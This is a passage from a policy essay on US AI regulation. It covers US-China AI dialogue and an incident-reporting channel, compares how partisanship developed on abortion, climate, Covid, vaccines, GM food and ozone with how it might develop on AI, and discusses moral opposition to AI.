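The United States and China, the countries with the most to lose from a race, have since started to talk. Their officials discussed AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, in talks led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, described the exchanges only as candid, in-depth and constructive.

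Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments published almost the same text, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The American version refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one to an "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Each side could present the deal to its own public in its own words. This was harmless because nothing depended on the dialogue's name, but using different words for "incident" would matter because the channel is for reporting incidents.

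In the September text, the two countries promised only to exchange views and set up the channel. On 10 November, Bessent went further in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two countries expected to swap best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would still fall well short of a shared testing standard, since each country could ignore the other's methods.

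Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said that the countries should cooperate to keep AI under human control. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the two leaders understood the promise in the same way, or whether either army will keep it. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next session in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

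Trump approved the talks without giving up the language of rivalry. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", a phrase that casts international rules as the project of a foreign-minded elite. The Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls three days before he met Xi. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve the talks. Trump's reputation for toughness on China probably helps too, because few Republicans will accuse him of surrender, though they might accuse a Democrat who signed the same text.

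Rival governments can apparently agree when both fear the same accident and have to give up little. A hotline is also easier to agree on because a president can set one up without the votes of 60 senators. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree to. A treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, more than a testing law needs.

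Even the hotline depends partly on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule would give American officials reports to pass on. Without such a federal rule, they would have to rely on state offices and whatever the companies chose to tell them.

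## How AI compares with abortion, climate, vaccines and other divided issues

Any law requiring American AI developers to report incidents has to pass a Congress that divides by party on most subjects. Voters in the two parties are still fairly close on AI, as they once were on abortion and climate change. In the table, the abortion and climate figures come from Gallup, and the rest come from Pew Research Center.

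| Issue | Answer | Early figures | Later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Should be legal under any circumstances | 1975: Democrats 19%, Republicans 18% | 2009: Democrats 31%, Republicans 12% |
| Climate change | Effects of warming have already begun | 1997: Democrats 46%, Republicans 47% | 2025: Democrats 91%, Republicans 31% |
| Covid-19 | Major threat to public health | March 2020: Democrats 59%, Republicans 33% | July 2020: Democrats 85%, Republicans 46% |
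| Genetically modified (GM) food | Worse for health than other food | – | 2016: Democrats 40%, Republicans 39% |
| AI | More concerned than excited | 2021: Democrats 31%, Republicans 45% | 2026: Democrats 56%, Republicans 49% |

Early agreement between the parties is a poor predictor of whether an issue will divide them later. Agreement lasted about 15 years on abortion and less than ten on climate. GM food had been on sale for two decades by 2016 and still did not divide the parties.

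### Abortion

Adams (1997), in *Abortion*, tested Carmines and Stimson's theory by comparing 176 roll-call votes on abortion in Congress from 1973 to 1994 with surveys of about 30,000 people over roughly the same period. Abortion was not a particularly partisan issue in Congress in the 1970s. Until 1979, Republican senators split over it in about the same proportion as Democrats in the House. By 1994, more than 80% of Democrats' votes were pro-choice and a similar share of Republicans' votes were pro-life.

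Voters took longer to divide by party. On average, Republican voters were more pro-choice than Democratic voters until the late 1980s. Among people Adams classed as pro-life, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 35 percentage points in 1972, but Republicans outnumbered Democrats by 18 points in 1992. Overall opinion on abortion barely changed in those 20 years. Adams therefore thinks people changed their party to fit their view of abortion, though no survey had followed the same people long enough to prove it.

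He found that almost no members of Congress had changed sides and that most of the shift came from new members replacing old ones. He argues that if pro-life Republicans were even one percentage point more likely to win than pro-choice Republicans, that advantage would compound over several elections. Anti-abortion groups did campaign against pro-choice Republicans in primaries. The mechanism may differ elsewhere, since some incumbents in California's State Assembly adapted to their party's new position.

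Adams could not show statistically that Congress led and voters followed, because he had only about 20 yearly observations. His better argument is that Democrats in Congress became more pro-choice while Democratic voters were still less pro-choice than Republican voters. The politicians therefore can't have been following their voters, though they may have been following activists.

Gallup's *Republicans', Dems' Abortion Views Grow More Polarized* also dates the change among voters to about 1990, 17 years after Roe v. Wade. The gap between Democrats and Republicans has kept growing, and in March 2026 Pew found it was the widest in nearly 20 years (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Largest gap between Democrats and Republicans on abortion legality*).

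If AI becomes a partisan issue the way abortion did, legislators have perhaps a decade in which cross-party deals remain fairly easy, and Republican primaries will be a better early warning of the divide than polls. In Pew's surveys, the party whose supporters are more concerned about AI has already changed once, much as the parties' supporters traded places on abortion.

The theory applies only to issues that cross party lines, stay prominent for years and are "easy", meaning that people can form an opinion without expertise. The claim that "AI will take your job and billionaires will keep the money" is easy in this sense, while a rule about who audits a safety plan is not. Populist framing may therefore help make AI the kind of issue that can realign the parties, even when the campaigner attacks neither of them.

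### Climate change and Covid-19

In July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Like the 99–1 vote against the AI moratorium, this vote united senators who did not have to agree on an alternative. Republican and Democratic voters also agreed that year that the effects of warming had begun. According to Gallup, 76% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans thought so by 2008, and the gap reached 60 points in 2025. The share of Republicans who think the news exaggerates global warming rose from 34% in 1997 to 71% in Gallup's 2026 poll.

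The party gap in concern about AI shifted by about 4 points a year between 2021 and 2026, at least as fast as the gap on climate, which grew by about 3 points a year from 1997 to 2008. The survey questions differ, and two-thirds of the shift on AI closed an earlier gap in the opposite direction, so the climate trend doesn't predict what will happen on AI. But today's 7-point gap on AI could be an early stage of a much larger one.

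In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2021) put more weight on Democratic politicians in explaining the climate divide than the usual account does, which is that fossil-fuel companies and conservative groups misled the public for decades. They combined nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 with measures of news content, and concluded that Republicans became more sceptical in reaction to what leading Democrats said. Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* quotes them as finding "relatively little evidence" that the misinformation campaign reached or influenced the public directly.

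Companies could have persuaded voters indirectly, through Republican politicians and donors. The effect of Democrats' statements is also hard to isolate, because Democrats probably talked most about climate when a treaty or a bill was in the news, which is also when its opponents spoke up.

If Merkley and Stecula are even partly right, the midterm campaign was risky for the testing coalition. Many Democrats advertised against technology companies or data centres, which may lead Republican voters to associate worry about AI with Democrats. Ma and Miles saw a similar reaction when people heard that the other party supported a trade agreement.

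Climate policy also shows that poll majorities don't guarantee legislation. Resources for the Future's *Climate Insights 2024* found that large majorities of Americans favoured various policies against warming, long after the parties had divided on the issue. In 2009, the House passed a bill to cap carbon emissions by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour. The Senate never voted on it, although Democrats held more seats there than the 56 they will have in January.

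Covid-19 divided Americans much faster. Shana Gadarian, Sara Wallace Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans between 20 and 23 March 2020, days after the first widespread closures. Republicans were already less worried than Democrats and less likely to say they followed official health advice, though more willing to restrict travel and trade across borders. Trump had played down the danger in public while many Democrats stressed it, so voters had clear cues from the start.

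Pandemics do not always divide people by party. Merkley and colleagues found that Canadian politicians of all parties took Covid-19 seriously in the spring of 2020, and that Canadians responded in much the same way whichever party they supported. A serious AI accident could also make politicians take positions within days. The public's response would then depend heavily on whether Trump and the Democratic leaders described the danger in similar terms. The kind of rule matters too, because closures and mask rules affected everyone's daily life, whereas a law requiring AI models to be tested would not affect ordinary voters unless an official withdrew a model they used.

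The parties also divided over childhood vaccination, on which they had long agreed. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Republicans who told Gallup that it was extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children fell by about half, to roughly a quarter, while the share of Democrats hardly changed. Many Republicans seem to have extended their distrust of the Covid-19 vaccines to older ones. Testing frontier AI models could become partisan in the same way if people associate it with a fight over data centres.

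### GM food and the ozone layer

The dispute over labelling GM food is a close precedent for the bargain that Obernolte and Trahan are attempting. Vermont had passed a law requiring labels from July 2016, and food companies wanted Congress to override it. In March 2016, a bill to override state laws and make labels voluntary won only 48 votes in the Senate. In July, the Senate voted 63 to 30 for a version that still overrode state laws but made disclosure mandatory, while letting companies use a scannable code instead of printed words.

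Many campaigners thought the code was a poor substitute for a label. The deal passed because industry accepted a national requirement in return for preemption, and because neither party had made opposition to GM food part of its identity. The comparison makes AI regulation look somewhat easier to pass than it is, since a label costs much less than an audit and no president was threatening to veto the GM food deal.

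Limits on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer caused even less party conflict. The Senate voted 83 to 0 in March 1988 to approve the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts them. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, had backed the treaty, although his interior secretary reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead. Scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes.

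Like the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, frontier AI has few producers, and some of them support regulation. But developers have no substitute to sell in place of a powerful model, and the evidence of danger is harder to interpret than the ozone hole over Antarctica. A president's support would help as much as it did with ozone. Republicans in Congress could accept from Trump much of what they might reject from a Democrat.

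### A line through both parties

Some people expect AI not to follow the climate pattern because it divides each party internally. *AIPolitics 18* (Saunders, 2026), a political scientist's essay from May, makes the most developed version of this argument. Saunders plots American politics on two axes, with economic views from left to right and social views from top to bottom. In 1960, the line that best separated Democrats from Republicans was nearly vertical because the parties differed mainly on economics. By 2024, it had turned about 90 degrees and separated socially liberal "cosmopolitans" from populists, and education was the strongest predictor of which side a voter was on.

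Saunders draws the AI dispute as a new vertical line crossing the party line. He places Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders on one side with Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, and Gavin Newsom and the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman on the other with JD Vance and Marc Andreessen. He describes the angles as a visual aid, not a statistical estimate.

This describes politicians' general attitudes to AI well, but it is less useful for predicting votes on a testing law. Saunders puts Alex Bores among the pro-AI Democrats, yet Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act and became the industry's main target. Someone can be optimistic about AI and still want strict tests. Hostility to AI companies is not enough to predict a vote either, since Saunders notes that the two parties' critics sound alike but propose different remedies.

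The map also gives a reason to think the split within each party will not last. On Saunders's axes, the line dividing opinion on AI runs roughly where the line between the parties ran in 1960. If AI makes jobs and the distribution of wealth the main subject of politics again, the parties could return to an economic divide that includes AI. Abortion also crossed party lines in the 1970s, and under Carmines and Stimson's theory, so does any issue that can realign the parties. Sponsors have a chance to pass legislation now because the parties are internally divided, but that chance may be gone in ten years.

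Saunders limits his argument to politicians, donors and policy experts, and expects voters to choose the party whose leaders share their views on technology, regulation and lost jobs. He and Alan Abramowitz have long argued that voters drive realignments at least as much as politicians do, because voters can sort themselves into parties once the parties' positions become clear. On that view, party leaders who agreed to keep AI out of politics could delay the sorting but probably not prevent it.

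### Other reasons AI might be different

AI also has weaker ties than abortion to religious, racial or regional identity. Religion shaped the abortion dispute early on, when legislators in California's Assembly divided more by denomination than by party. There is less evidence on AI, but a person's church or home state does not yet imply a position on auditing frontier models.

But such ties can form later. Southern Baptists and other groups opposed to abortion had traditionally supported the Democratic Party, so their religion did not make them Republicans until the parties changed. Religious leaders have also entered the AI debate. Saunders describes how Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical condemned some uses of AI as "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death", which puts Vance, a Catholic who has argued for rapid development, in an awkward position. Education is another possible link,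 since it already divides the parties and AI threatens the work of many graduates. If graduates come to fear AI more than other workers do, Democrats will have more reason to oppose it.

The surveys showed that concern about AI is similar in both parties, but so was concern about climate in 1997. The similarity would be stronger evidence that AI will avoid a partisan divide if it lasted through several years of partisan campaigning, as it did for GM food. So far, a small gap between the parties has been emerging.

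The best reason for optimism is that much of the AI dispute concerns money and technical detail. Negotiators can compromise between a 48-hour and a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, exempt companies below a certain revenue, or accept preemption of state laws in exchange for audits. Evidence could also change minds, for example if a senator learns that a model failed a test. Adams describes abortion, by contrast, as a moral issue rather than a technical one, and says that new information or expert testimony does little to change people's opinions of it.

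Climate policy is also about money and technical detail, yet it still became polarised. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) suggests why. Scientists agree about climate change and evolution, and many American conservatives doubt both. How much political news conservatives followed was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Voters seem to rely more on politicians when a question is technical and they have no prior belief about it. Party leaders may therefore find technical issues easier to polarise in public, even if negotiators also find them easier to settle in private. A bill's sponsor would do well to get agreement on the text before the bill attracts wide public attention.

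The final difference is that experts and companies disagree among themselves about AI. Neither party can claim that all experts are on its side. A Republican who wants testing can also point to developers who want it. Their support makes it harder to present a testing law as an attack on business, which is how many Republicans saw limits on carbon emissions.

Disagreement among experts can also make polarisation worse, since each party can cite the experts it prefers. Trump's allies already cite technologists who consider the warnings about AI exaggerated, while Democrats can cite researchers who fear extinction. The older cases do not show which effect is stronger. Scientists broadly agreed about both the ozone layer and climate change, but the parties agreed only on the ozone layer. A shared testing standard could help, because rival experts would at least be arguing about the same results.

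The best evidence that AI is becoming a partisan issue, as climate did, is the finding that beliefs about AI's economic effects already follow party lines. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about whom AI would help and harm, then used a statistical method to group them by their pattern of answers. One large group expected AI to harm consumers and replace workers. Dolan reports that this group preferred policies that delay job losses, while optimists preferred policies that help workers adapt.

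This sounds like the start of a familiar argument about markets and regulation, which the parties could easily take up. It probably matters more for policies on jobs than for safety tests, though the survey's groups were not designed to explain views on testing. A testing law kept separate from the argument about jobs therefore has a better chance of avoiding the division. Populist campaigns usually combine the two issues because most voters care mainly about jobs.

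### People who oppose AI on moral grounds

Besides party conflict, compromise may be harder because some people in both parties think that using AI is simply wrong. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues tried to measure this moral opposition in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They analysed American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that those about AI contained roughly as much moral language as those about GM food and vaccines.

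They then asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, such as art and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed a given use outright. Most of these opponents also gave three kinds of answer that psychologists treat as signs of a moral conviction:

- They would still be opposed if the consequences were good.
- They thought a small amount was as wrong as a large amount.
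- They thought it was wrong everywhere, whatever other people believed.

If "most" applies to each use, more than 3% of Americans had a moral objection to the least opposed use, and more than 22% had one to the most opposed use. Answers about different uses also fitted a single underlying attitude, so someone who condemned AI art was likely to condemn other uses too.

The researchers gave some participants a task that AI could help with 75 and 573 days later. Participants used AI 42% less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moral opposition. These attitudes seem to last much longer than the effects of the speeches in Battiston and colleagues' study. But moral objections were not randomly assigned, so other differences between participants could explain some of the result. Some people who say that no benefit would change their mind may also say so because they do not believe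 the benefits are real.

It is unclear whether this opposition divides along party lines. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* looked for personal characteristics that predicted opposition to particular uses of AI, but neither version's summary mentions party. Related studies conflict. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found in five survey experiments that conservatives were more averse to AI in important decisions. Dolan (2025), in *Conservatives are more receptive to AI-generated recommendations than liberals, study finds*, describes experiments on films, music and recipes that found the opposite. Conservatives' views may depend more on the stakes of the decision, or attitudes may have changed after ChatGPT. Neither set of studies measured moral conviction.

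Moral conviction can block a deal even if both parties contain equal numbers of people who object on moral grounds. The legislator in the earlier example accepted a bill stricter than her ideal because she preferred it to no law at all. Someone who thinks it wrong to build powerful AI would not reason this way. A testing law permits any model that passes, so she may think a stricter test still allows something wrong. Timothy Ryan found in *No Compromise* (2017) that people with moralised attitudes opposed compromises, punished politicians who made them and gave up material gains. Offering such voters compensation or a lower electricity bill may not help, and some may see it as a bribe.

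Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also found that people with moral objections usually gave practical reasons for them. A sponsor could therefore answer a complaint about accuracy or water use and still face the same opposition. In a later essay, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that rejecting AI regardless of its consequences could be reasonable, but questions whether it is, given what people know about AI.

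Congress can still act when moral opposition is common, as it did on GM food. In a survey of 859 Americans published in 2016, Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin found that 64% opposed GM food. Of those opponents, 71% (45% of the whole sample) wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. Congress passed the labelling compromise the same year. Few senators had reason to fear losing a primary over it, so people who rejected any compromise had little power to punish senators for compromising.

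AI's moral opponents may have more power, because unions, artists and well-funded campaign groups are already active in elections. Sponsors could try to address some moral objections in separate bills, such as a ban on AI companions for children, and limit the testing law to matters people can bargain over. Such a ban might attract votes from both parties, as the law against sexual deepfakes did. It would not satisfy people who object to frontier AI itself, and they would still have to decide whether a tested model is better than an untested one.
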